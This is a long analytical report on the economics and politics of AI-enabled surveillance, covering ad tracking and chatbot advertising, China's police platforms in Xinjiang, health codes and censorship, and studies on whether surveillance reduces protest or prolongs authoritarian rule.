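Companies have a financial reason to collect data on everyone, because the data helps them choose which ads to show. When a person opens a free app, the app's owner usually holds an automatic auction for the ad space. Each advertiser offers a price per click, and software predicts how likely the person is to click on each ad. The price multiplied by that probability is the revenue the owner can expect from showing the ad. The predictions improve with data on what the person has read, bought and searched for.

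Suppose 1,000 people open an app. Half of them are runners and half are new parents. A shoe shop and a pram shop each pay $2 per click, and people click on 4% of the ads that suit them and on none of the others. If the app shows each person one of the two ads at random, it gets 20 clicks and earns $40. If it has data on which group each person belongs to, it can show everyone the ad that suits them, get 40 clicks and earn $80.

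The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff built a wider theory on this business in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that Google found in the early 2000s that it could use people's search data for more than improving search. She calls the data left over after a service meets its own needs "behavioural surplus". Companies turn it into predictions of what people will do and sell these to advertisers. In her account, competition pushes companies from watching people towards steering them, because the most reliable way to predict behaviour is to influence it.

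Critics accept much of Zuboff's description of these companies but dispute her explanation. Evgeny Morozov argued in a 2019 review that she treats data extraction as the companies' purpose, when it is one of several ways they seek profit and market power. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), argued that she takes the advertising industry's boasts about its ability to persuade people too seriously, and that the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly.

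Estimates of how much tracking is worth to companies vary too widely to settle the question. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in 2020 that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting earned 52% less than ads shown to comparable people who had not. In 2019, Veronica Marotta and colleagues found that a tracking cookie raised revenue by only about 4% on a large media company's websites. A larger test came in 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 9% of that year's advertising revenue. It responded partly by investing in AI that could choose ads well with less tracking data.

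Advertising gives some of the largest investors in AI a reason to spend. Meta earned about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and better prediction raises that income directly. If mass surveillance includes commercial tracking, as the definition used here allows, surveillance is a main reason for AI investment at Meta and an important one at Google.

### Advertising in chatbots

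People tell chatbots things that an advertising system would otherwise have to infer. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads that people see, starting on December 16. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or political views to select ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

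In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said it would match ads to the topic of a conversation and could also draw on past chats. It also said that advertisers would not see the conversations and that ads would not change the answers. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

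OpenAI sold subscriptions and access to its models for years before it showed an ad, which suggests that advertising is more a way to pay for chatbots than the reason for building them. The incentive may change once the income arrives, because a company that depends on advertising has a commercial reason to keep conversations and analyse them closely.

### What drives the present boom

In early 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion in capital spending for the year, Google's parent company Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion, and Meta forecast $115–135 billion. With Microsoft, the total came to around $650 billion, most of it for data centres and the chips inside them. The Information puts the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, at $216 billion in its latest fiscal year, up from $27 billion three years earlier.

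Hikvision, Palantir and Flock's combined sales of $22 billion are about 3% of the four companies' spending and about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. The comparison is rough, because the vendors' figures are sales and the others measure what companies spend on building AI. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. If a tenth of China's public security budget and a tenth of US intelligence spending went on AI, which is probably generous because much of both budgets pays for staff, the total would be about $30 billion a year, still under 5% of what the four companies spend.

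The companies give reasons other than surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft point mainly to demand for cloud services, meaning computing that other businesses rent from them. AI developers sell tools for writing code and automating office work. Alphabet lists cloud customers, new models, and better results for advertisers. Companies choose these explanations with investors in mind and would be unlikely to admit wanting to monitor the public, but their actions fit the explanations. Amazon, which planned to spend the most, earns most of its money from shopping and cloud computing. Some cloud demand does come from security agencies, such as the British agencies whose data Amazon hosts. Secret budgets could hide more, but the hidden amount would have to be very large to make surveillance a main reason for the investment.

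Even companies that grew by selling surveillance technology have shifted to other kinds of AI. The Chinese company SenseTime made its name in face recognition, and its systems for cities brought in about 46% of its revenue in 2021. By 2024, generative AI, which produces text and images, brought in about 64%.

The evidence supports the claims that surveillance funds some AI and that it partly shaped early computer vision, with the strongest evidence for face and gait recognition. It does not support the claim that police and intelligence demand drives the present boom. The evidence that commercial tracking drives investment is stronger, but mostly for companies that depend on advertising revenue. A government that wants to watch its population can therefore benefit from hundreds of billions of dollars that others are spending on AI for different reasons. Cutting surveillance budgets would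 do little to slow the fall in the price of analysis, and states that could never have paid to develop surveillance software can now buy it.

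## What has China built, and how does it work in practice?

China has gone further than any other state in using cheap data collection and analysis for political control, so its record is the best guide to how the technology works in practice. Outsiders see only part of that record. Leaked files, a copy of a police app and interviews with former officials show how officers used particular tools. Tenders, the notices in which public offices invite companies to bid for work, show what an office wanted to buy, but not whether the equipment arrived or worked. Sales pitches and local governments' announcements are weaker evidence still. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns that vendors and officials both have a motive to exaggerate because Beijing has made AI a national priority.

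### Cameras, identity numbers and police databases

Skynet, which Ryan and colleagues date to 2011, is a national programme that puts cameras in busy public places. A magazine belonging to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave the total as 20 million cameras in 2017. No complete official count exists, and outside estimates for the whole country go as high as about 600 million. The larger figures probably include cameras owned by shops and housing estates, which the police cannot necessarily watch live. A second programme, Sharp Eyes, named after a Mao-era saying that the masses have sharp eyes, spread to villages and small towns from the mid-2010s. In some, residents could watch the street cameras on their televisions and report what they saw.

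Many cities also run a "city brain", a control centre that combines camera footage with other data. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations, and by 2021 it had at least 290,000 cameras. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that it shared just over 8,000 video channels with the police, which suggests that the police did not automatically receive footage from every camera on the network. In 2023 one town in the district invited bids for software that would, among other things, raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, but the tender did not specify what kind of crowd.

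Real-name registration ties records to named people. Every citizen has a national identity number and needs it to get a phone number, buy a train ticket or check into a hotel. The Chinese police can therefore often join records by this one number, while an investigator in another country might have to match them by postcode and date of birth.

China's police began to connect their files around 2000, under a programme called the Golden Shield. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes classified blueprints from 2009 for the programme's second phase, which IBM worked on with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor. One stated aim was to "consolidate Communist Party rule". The resulting databases let officers track "key persons", including dissidents and people who repeatedly complain to the government.

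Combining the records has been harder than collecting them. Ryan and colleagues conclude that officials see integrating data across departments and regions as a large unfinished task, and hope newer AI will do much of it.

### Party committees, grids and informants

In *The Sentinel State* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance is above all labour-intensive. He traces the present system to 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing. To avoid ever having to do that again, the Party built up its capacity for preventive repression, or stopping dissent before it becomes public.

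China has only about 2 million uniformed police. If it had as many secret police per person as East Germany did, the secret police alone would number 8.5 million, Pei calculates in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). The Party avoids this expense by spreading the work across the police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. Its political-legal committees coordinate them at every level of government, and no communist regime in the Soviet bloc had an equivalent to these committees.

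Officials divide neighbourhoods into grids of roughly 1,000 people or 300 households. Each grid has an attendant who is supposed to patrol it and use a phone app to report problems, from blocked drains to quarrels that might turn into protests. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung 2024), Pei calls the grids a work in progress because the attendants need paying and their reports are hard to combine.

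The Party also has informants. Pei uses yearbooks published by Chinese counties to estimate that 0.7–1.1% of the population, or 9.8–15.4 million people, serve as general informants, mostly without pay. The share was similar in East Germany, at a little over 1%, although many Chinese informants probably do much less. About 3% of their reports concern people the state regards as enemies. The rest cover the public mood and local troubles, which lets officials deal with complaints early. The police run a separate set of informants. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10% of these infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the rest pass on whatever they hear.

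Two official watch lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Around politically sensitive dates, local officials may assign five people to watch one person on the lists. Watching a tenth of 10 million listed people this way would take 5 million watchers, so Pei expects the system to struggle if an economic slump doubles the number of people it has to follow.

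Kang's investigation illustrates the labour involved with the case of Yang Guoliang, a farmer in Jiangsu province who has spent 16 years contesting the seizure of his family's land. The government receives the family's train bookings, phone calls and purchases, and more than a dozen cameras surround the house. But it still takes men in masks to stop family members who try to go to Beijing to petition, often before they leave. According to charging documents, the case cost the police about $37,000.

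Pei's totals are rough, as he acknowledges, because he extrapolates from the counties that published figures. Yearbooks are also more likely to mention meetings and recruits than classified software, so his method may understate what the technology contributes. But his main evidence is hard to dismiss because it comes from officials describing their own work to other officials.

### There is no single social credit score

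In China, "social credit" covers several schemes with different owners and purposes, although *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes a social credit system that "tracks behaviour across domains". The government does not give every citizen a score that rises and falls with their behaviour, though many people outside China believe it does.

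China's cabinet published a plan for social credit in 2014, and most of what followed concerns whether companies pay taxes, honour contracts and obey safety rules. Government agencies also keep blacklists. The best known is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have not complied with a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Some cities scored residents, adding points for volunteering and deducting them for traffic offences, but these trials stayed local and mostly offered small rewards. Sesame Credit, which foreign reporters often mistook for a national score, was a voluntary product of Alibaba's finance affiliate.

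The blacklists can still serve political ends. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, could no longer book a flight after he lost a defamation case. But the ban was a court penalty enforced through a ticketing system, and a person who is not on a blacklist has no score to worry about.

The closest match to the popular picture of citizen scoring was in Xinjiang, where Kang reports that officials often rated residents on a 100-point scale. They deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur.

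### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the far north-west, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in July 2009, according to the official count. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told Kang that officials blamed the police for missing the warning signs, partly because their databases were separate. The government began to combine data from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded information on three generations of relatives of people it considered suspicious.

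After a bombing at Urumqi's railway station in 2014, President Xi Jinping ordered a crackdown. The authorities installed cameras, recruited nearly 100,000 officers and set up more than 7,000 police posts, often a few hundred metres apart. They also sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to question people in their homes.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combined the results. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed account of it. The organisation obtained the phone app that officers used with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered a version from November 2017. The app's code showed the forms that officers filled in and the kinds of alert they received. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could not see how the central system chose which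 people to flag.

Officers used the app to enter personal details, report anything suspicious and carry out "investigative missions" that the central system sent them. A mission could begin because a household had used an unusual amount of electricity. The officer had to choose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or "no explanation". A mission could also begin because somebody had stayed abroad too long, a phone had dropped off the network, a relative had a new phone number, or the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many services for getting around censorship. It also treated preaching the Quran without permission as suspicious, but most of its flags did not mention religion or ethnicity.

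Much of this did not need advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that many of the rules took the form "if a, then b". For example, if a driver was not the car's owner, officials were to investigate. Machines collected the data, some of it at checkpoints that secretly copied the identifying codes of people's phones, but officials had to do the investigating. One official described colleagues whose eyes were red from overwork. The app also scored officials' performance, so their superiors could see who was falling behind. This eased the principal-agent problem, but it also pushed officials to produce results whether or not the suspicions were sound.

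The platform's link to detention is well documented. In one week of June 2017 it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and held another 706 on criminal charges, together about two in three of those flagged. Credible estimates of the number of people in the camps during the campaign reach about a million.

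Officials made these decisions along with the software. Administrators questioned people, worked out risk scores and chose whom to detain. Five former officers and administrators told Kang that officials also set arrest quotas, as did Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher who had to collect information on her neighbours. The tools were often wrong. A former police officer who checked identity cards found that cameras frequently misidentified people, and when a bug marked hundreds of people as high-risk, engineers had to rush out a fix to free them. But Nureli Abliz, one of the three engineers, recalled that officers were told that "computers cannot lie". The campaign had to fill quotas, so a long list of names was useful even if it was inaccurate. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist, was sent to a camp after the platform flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. The system also flagged a young policeman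 who had sent many people to the camps.

The Xinjiang government says that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group. It told the Associated Press that there had been no large-scale human rights violations. But few of the behaviours on the app's lists had a clear connection to terrorism, which is hard to reconcile with the government's stated purpose.

Foreign companies supplied much of the equipment and some of the ideas. Landasoft, a Shanghai company, sold Chinese police i2, an IBM program that maps connections between people, phones and events, and then wrote its own version. One of its project managers wrote in a leaked email that "the platform is developed based on i2." Kang reports that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP. Human Rights Watch found procurement notices that name a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor as the platform's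 supplier. Both accounts can be true if Landasoft provided the analysis software for a larger contract.

The police also relied on database software from Oracle and Microsoft. The American company Thermo Fisher sold them DNA sequencers. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until US sanctions ended this work. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police. Microsoft, Amazon and others played down their role or said they had obeyed export rules.

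Kang concludes more broadly that American companies "to a large degree" designed and built the system. This is easier to support for the early databases than for the present network. Sales fell sharply after 2019, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the foreign products, although maintenance contracts for the older American systems continue.

Surveillance remains heaviest in regions whose loyalty the Party doubts. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes research by Mishel Kondi of C4ADS, an American non-profit, who searched more than 300,000 procurement records for projects in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such records show where the money went, but not whether other regions operate anything like the IJOP.

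### The health codes

During the covid-19 pandemic, digital health codes controlled the movements of hundreds of millions of people outside Xinjiang. Hangzhou introduced a health code with Alibaba's help in February 2020, and other places soon copied it. An app showed each person a colour. Green allowed them to travel and enter public buildings, while yellow or red could mean quarantine. People whose code turned red by mistake often got no clear explanation and had no effective way to appeal.

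In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' accounts. In June, depositors who planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red. City investigators later announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were not in Zhengzhou. The investigators punished five officials, including a senior member of the city's political-legal committee, the kind of Party body that Pei describes. An official with access to the database could change a code's colour without any sophisticated software. The protests continued, and in July men in plain clothes beat protesters who had gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou. The authorities began to repay smaller depositors a few days later.

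On November 24, 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many people in China blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. Vigils in several cities turned into protests against the "zero-covid" policy, and some people called for Xi to step down. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which left censors no text to search for and gave the White Paper protests their name.

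When Cheung asked why the protests had surprised the government, Pei pointed to their timing. They broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and local ones had to wait for orders from Beijing. Elsewhere in the interview he said that, more generally, the system monitors known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones.

The government announced a broad easing of the restrictions on December 7. Protest was probably only one cause, because the virus was already spreading out of control and local governments were short of money. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) treats the reversal as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government sets its controls so tightly that they provoke anger, then loosens them abruptly. Meanwhile, the police were tracing the protesters. Ryan and colleagues report that police visited the homes of people who had covered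 their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them not to protest again. Detentions continued for weeks. Those held included Cao Zhixin, a young book editor in Beijing, who had recorded a video asking the public not to let her and her friends disappear.

Surveillance was much better at finding protesters afterwards than at preventing the protests. One episode cannot establish whether surveillance reduces unrest on average.

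### Language models in policing and censorship

Older camera systems could recognise a known face but not what a crowd was doing. The police hope that language models will fill this gap, an effort officials call "intelligentization". In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American think tank RAND, Mei (2026) finds that the Party increasingly relies on intelligentization to manage threats to its rule, and that it might create new weaknesses as it removes old ones.

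The change sped up in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Within weeks Hangzhou announced that its city brain was using it, and many police bureaus made similar announcements. The evidence for particular uses varies in quality. Security Today's *China is building the world's largest AI-powered surveillance system* summarises tenders and products that the *Financial Times* reviewed. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports what iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, tells the police its software can do. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) covers a leak.

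| Use | Example | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searching video | Cameras whose footage officers can search with phrases such as "woman in a red hat" | Products and tenders (Security Today) |
| Planning police work | A DeepSeek platform in Weiyuan County that analyses suspects' movements and vehicles | Police bureau's announcement (Ryan and colleagues) |
| Interpreting emergency calls | iFlytek software that infers when a caller is hinting at a crime | Sales claim (The New York Times) |
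| Tracking foreigners | A platform for the police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing | Leak (Human Rights in China) |
| Advising on arrests | Shanghai's 206 System, older than the current models, which weighs more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job and credit history | Two academics with inside access (Ryan and colleagues) |

Only the last of these comes with an independent account of the system in use. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI in city brains is still at an early stage, and Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes the police as exploring the technology in October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so actual use may be further along than the published evidence shows.

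Language barriers have limited surveillance in some of the places where the Party most wants it. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because the market, about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, is too small to justify the cost. The state therefore funds a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory's website describes plans for a platform that would monitor opinion and give early warning of trouble. The platform is a stated research goal, and no outsider has shown that it works.

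The evidence on censorship is firmer. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of China's largest internet companies, screen posts automatically and sell similar tools to smaller companies, which the law holds responsible for what their users post. People still make the difficult decisions. Ryan and colleagues read 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found employers looking for reviewers with "political acumen" who could recognise satire and coded references. The reviewers' corrections help improve the software. Most of the jobs paid between $420 and $840 a month, which is low for a big Chinese city but far more than software costs for the same volume of posts, so companies are evidently paying for judgment that their software lacks.

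*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay the Carnegie Endowment published in March, describes censorship reaching private chats. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, reported that a joke he sent a colleague about immortality vanished from his phone and never arrived. Nathan Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, relies on such reports and other people's research and presents no new measurements. He argues that because people are afraid to speak openly, the censors' software has few examples of real dissent to learn from. He also finds it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of control. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent RMB 1.33 trillion on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than the official military budget of RMB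 1.19 trillion.

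## Does surveillance reduce protest and lengthen authoritarian rule?

Xinjiang and the White Paper protests show how Chinese police used surveillance in particular places, but they don't show what would have happened there without it. To learn whether surveillance reduces unrest in general, researchers compare many places over many years. The best-known such study, *AI-tocracy* by Beraja and colleagues, examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy face-recognition software, whether that software then reduces unrest, and whether the purchases make the sellers more innovative. If all three are true, a regime and its AI industry could keep strengthening each other.

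### Police purchases after unrest

The economists took their record of unrest from GDELT, a public database in which software logs the type, place and date of events reported in news from around the world. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of the events in an average prefecture were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. The economists matched these events with purchases by local police, using the same contracts and companies as the earlier research on police footage.

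They then followed each prefecture from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), police purchases of face-recognition AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events, far above the average of 2.4 per prefecture per quarter, because a few prefectures had much more unrest than the rest. After an increase of that size, police signed roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

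Police purchases of AI barely rose in the quarters before unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the only systematic evidence that surveillance software replaces officers, although it covers hiring, not the total size of the force.

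### Using the weather to test whether AI works

It is harder to find out whether the software reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Places with the most software might therefore have the most unrest even if the software reduces it, so a simple comparison would mislead.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather because it changes the amount of unrest and the police cannot influence it. If people in two equally discontented prefectures are thinking of joining a wave of protests and a thunderstorm hits one prefecture, the storm may keep people there at home, whatever the police have bought. The economists could then test whether good protest weather produces less unrest where the police already own more AI than where they own less.

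They collected 18 daily weather measurements, such as rain, thunder, wind and visibility, from 260 stations. They combined these with each other and with a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the most useful was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. From the selected combinations, they estimated how much unrest to expect in each prefecture and quarter.

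In prefectures with an average amount of police AI, unrest rose by about 0.92 standard deviations for each standard deviation of weather more favourable to protest. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the effect of the weather fell by half or slightly more. Cameras without the AI software did not reduce unrest.

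Several checks support the idea that police AI was responsible. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. The same was true of a history of unrest and of having local leaders with a good chance of promotion, who might have worked harder to keep order. Adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the result.

The companies gained too. Those that won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years, a rise of 48.6%, with about half of them for commercial customers. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in similarly restless places. The software result is less certain when measured against those other companies. The gap is 9.8 products, but it shrinks to four, which could be due to chance,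 after adjusting for company size and contract value. The economists think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, since money is one way contracts help.

### How much the Chinese evidence can bear

The estimate that AI weakens the effect of the weather by a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the test, it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The estimate passes the threshold when the economists adjust for population.

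Weather also does not strongly predict local unrest on its own, so the design depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere. The test therefore partly captures how prefectures respond to a national wave of protest. If police forces that buy more AI are also better at handling such waves in ordinary ways, some of the effect attributed to the software would come from ordinary policing. The checks on hiring and promotion cover two versions of this problem, but there could be others.

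The study's one-quarter reduction applies to surges in protest, not to the total number of protests. By its coefficients, one standard deviation more AI went with only about 0.15 fewer events per quarter in average weather, or 6% of the usual number. Most of the benefit to the police came when conditions favoured protest. The 6% is probably too low, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, and this hides some of its effect.

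Another difficulty is that GDELT relies on news reports, so a police force that keeps protests out of the news would look the same in the data as one that prevents them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, that counts from Radio Free Asia are similar, and that the results hold separately for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. This evidence makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

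*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, supports the main finding with different data. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China and compared the results with 136,330 protests. Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Having many cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. In the most heavily watched places, cameras did reduce protest within about 200 metres, though some of it may have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The researchers suggest that visible cameras make people careful about where they stand, while face recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, though, and it has the same problem that police choose where to buy the technology.

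Both studies concern face recognition. Beraja and colleagues' data on contracts end in 2019 and their data on unrest end in 2020, before language models could sort messages at low cost. The effect could be larger now, or smaller if people have learned to avoid the tools. The economists claim only that AI contributes to the state's ability to coerce, not that China's political stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". Their data also do not cover splits among leaders, and local unrest seldom threatens the government in Beijing.

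### Comparing dictatorships

Researchers have to compare countries to find out whether the same tools help regimes survive, because China has had one ruling party throughout the period. Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of how governments behaved online. It has six parts: censoring social media, monitoring it, shutting it down, shutting down the internet, filtering websites, and replacing foreign platforms with state-controlled ones. Only monitoring social media is surveillance in the sense used here, so this broad study of digital control is a weak test of mass surveillance.

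They compared each dictatorship with itself over time, from 2001 to 2017. When its index rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one anti-government protest the following year fell by about four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so protest remained common. A separate measure of the number of protests fell by 6–10%.

After a disputed election in 2013, Cambodia's government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafés in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and gave itself more power over telecom companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used violence against demonstrators, and in November 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, so the fall cannot be attributed to digital repression alone.

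Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased digital repression, torture and political killing also increased, and they found no support for the idea that the violence came first. Their explanation is that surveillance helps a government identify whom to attack. In Egypt, for instance, the government reportedly installed spying software on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to help arrest at least 33 opposition figures. Similarly, Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government used more targeted violence when it could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate violence when it could not. By contrast, in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), an MIT economist suggests that autocracies may come to look less violent because they can discourage unrest before it happens.

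The evidence on regime survival is much weaker. A comparison across regimes linked one more unit of digital repression to a 1.3-percentage-point lower chance of collapse in a given year, which would be a large effect given the average chance of 3.7%. But two other common statistical methods showed no reliable effect. When Frantz and colleagues tested whether regimes became safer after increasing their own digital repression, the estimate was close to zero. The regimes that repressed more online may have been stronger to begin with.

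Chance could also have strongly affected these results, because only 41 regimes collapsed in the whole sample. Even the larger estimate would amount to around 14 fewer collapses in 17 years if every regime raised its score by one unit. A real effect of moderate size could easily go undetected, and an apparent effect could easily arise by chance.

The average pattern does not hold in every country. Tunisia's old regime had the third-highest score in the index, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters overthrew it in 2011. Sudan also scored high, but the army removed its president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2019 after months of protest.

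Digital repression is only one possible reason that protest movements have succeeded less often. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government had succeeded since 2010, down from about two-thirds in the 1990s. Chenoweth attributed the fall partly to governments learning how to respond, but also to smaller crowds and to movements relying too much on street demonstrations organised online.

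### Arresting a few instead of satisfying many

If surveillance changes how rulers treat the public, counting protests will miss part of its effect. Xu Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that surveillance lets a ruler replace co-optation with targeted repression.

Suppose a county has 100,000 residents and 50 of them would organise an uprising if conditions were bad enough. If the government doesn't know who they are, it has to keep most of the county content, for example by paying for better schools and clinics. Once it has their names, it can arrest them and save the money. Surveillance therefore makes life worse even for people who would never have protested, because the ruler has less reason to satisfy them.

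Xu tested the idea with the early, database-centred phase of China's Golden Shield. Counties got their surveillance systems at different times, so he compared how counties changed after getting one with how others changed in the same years. Public security spending and arrests of political activists rose, and provision of public goods fell. As in the study by Beraja and colleagues, counties that got systems early may have differed from the rest in other ways, although comparing changes instead of levels removes the effect of any differences that stay constant.

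It isn't clear whether this helps a regime last longer. Arrests may be a cheaper way to stay in power, but a government that spends less on the public may have fewer supporters when a crisis comes. Xu's data cover arrests and budgets, so we can't determine from them which effect is larger.

### Repression that prevents its own evidence

In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu model a contest between a government, which decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group, which decides how much to put into mobilising. In the model, better technology can increase abuse, even though the government could get the same protection with fewer arrests. Each act of prevention achieves more, so the government has a reason to do more of it, while the opposition is more likely to fail. The result is theoretical,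 and because the model has only two players, it leaves out coups and officials with interests of their own.

Successful prevention is also hard to measure, because the protest never takes place. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, estimate it from how predictable protests are. In their model, an opposition can plan a protest openly or in secret. Planning in secret is more difficult, but it makes it harder for the government to intervene. The government blocks a protest, for example by closing a square, whenever it thinks one is likely enough. Under a highly preventive government, the protests that do happen are therefore mostly ones that few people expected, because the government would have blocked those that were easy to predict.

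The economists applied this using security alerts from Crisis24, a company that warns businesses and travellers about disruption. Their main index covers each country and month from 2010 to 2019 and depends on whether an alert announced a protest in advance. An advance alert means that people could plan in public, so prevention was limited. The alerts appear fairly reliable. They captured more than 89% of severe natural disasters, which have objective records, while the closest open database captured 38%. However, the alerts missed many small protests.

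Zimbabwe illustrates the difference between preventing protest and suppressing it. In March 2011 the authorities heard that the opposition planned a march, so they sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. The United States expressed concern. In August 2018 soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election, and the United States later imposed new sanctions.

More widely, too, suppression predicted sanctions and prevention did not. This gives even governments that care nothing for their citizens a reason to stop protests early and quietly. Andirin and colleagues also found that when export prices for a country's commodities rose, which brings in money for the state, prevention increased but suppression did not. It seems reasonable to expect cheaper surveillance to have the same effect, but they did not test this, and their index cannot separate phone monitoring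 from road closures. Their results do mean that a lack of protest is poor evidence that a country has become freer or its government more popular.

### Iran's cameras and the dress code

Iran's government invested heavily in digital control and then faced one of the largest uprisings in its history, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that surveillance prevents unrest.

In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in custody in Iran after the morality police arrested her over the way she wore her headscarf. Security forces killed at least 551 people in the protests that followed. The government then shifted some of its enforcement of the dress code from patrols to electronic surveillance. In April 2023, the police announced that they would use cameras to identify and warn women without headscarves. An app called Nazer let police and approved members of the public report the number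 plate of a car carrying an uncovered woman, along with the place and time. The owner received a text message, and the police could impound the car after repeated warnings. The authorities also flew drones over public places and installed face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university. In March 2025, UN investigators condemned this as part of a wider pattern of "online, app-based repression", according to Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025).

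Outsiders don't know how often face recognition identified people correctly. It was hardly necessary for women in cars, because the police could use a number plate to find the owner and a phone number. Despite the system, many women in Tehran and other cities continued to go out without a headscarf, and in December 2024 the government put off a stricter dress law. The automatic penalties gave individual women more to lose by defying the rules, but too many did so for the police to deal with.

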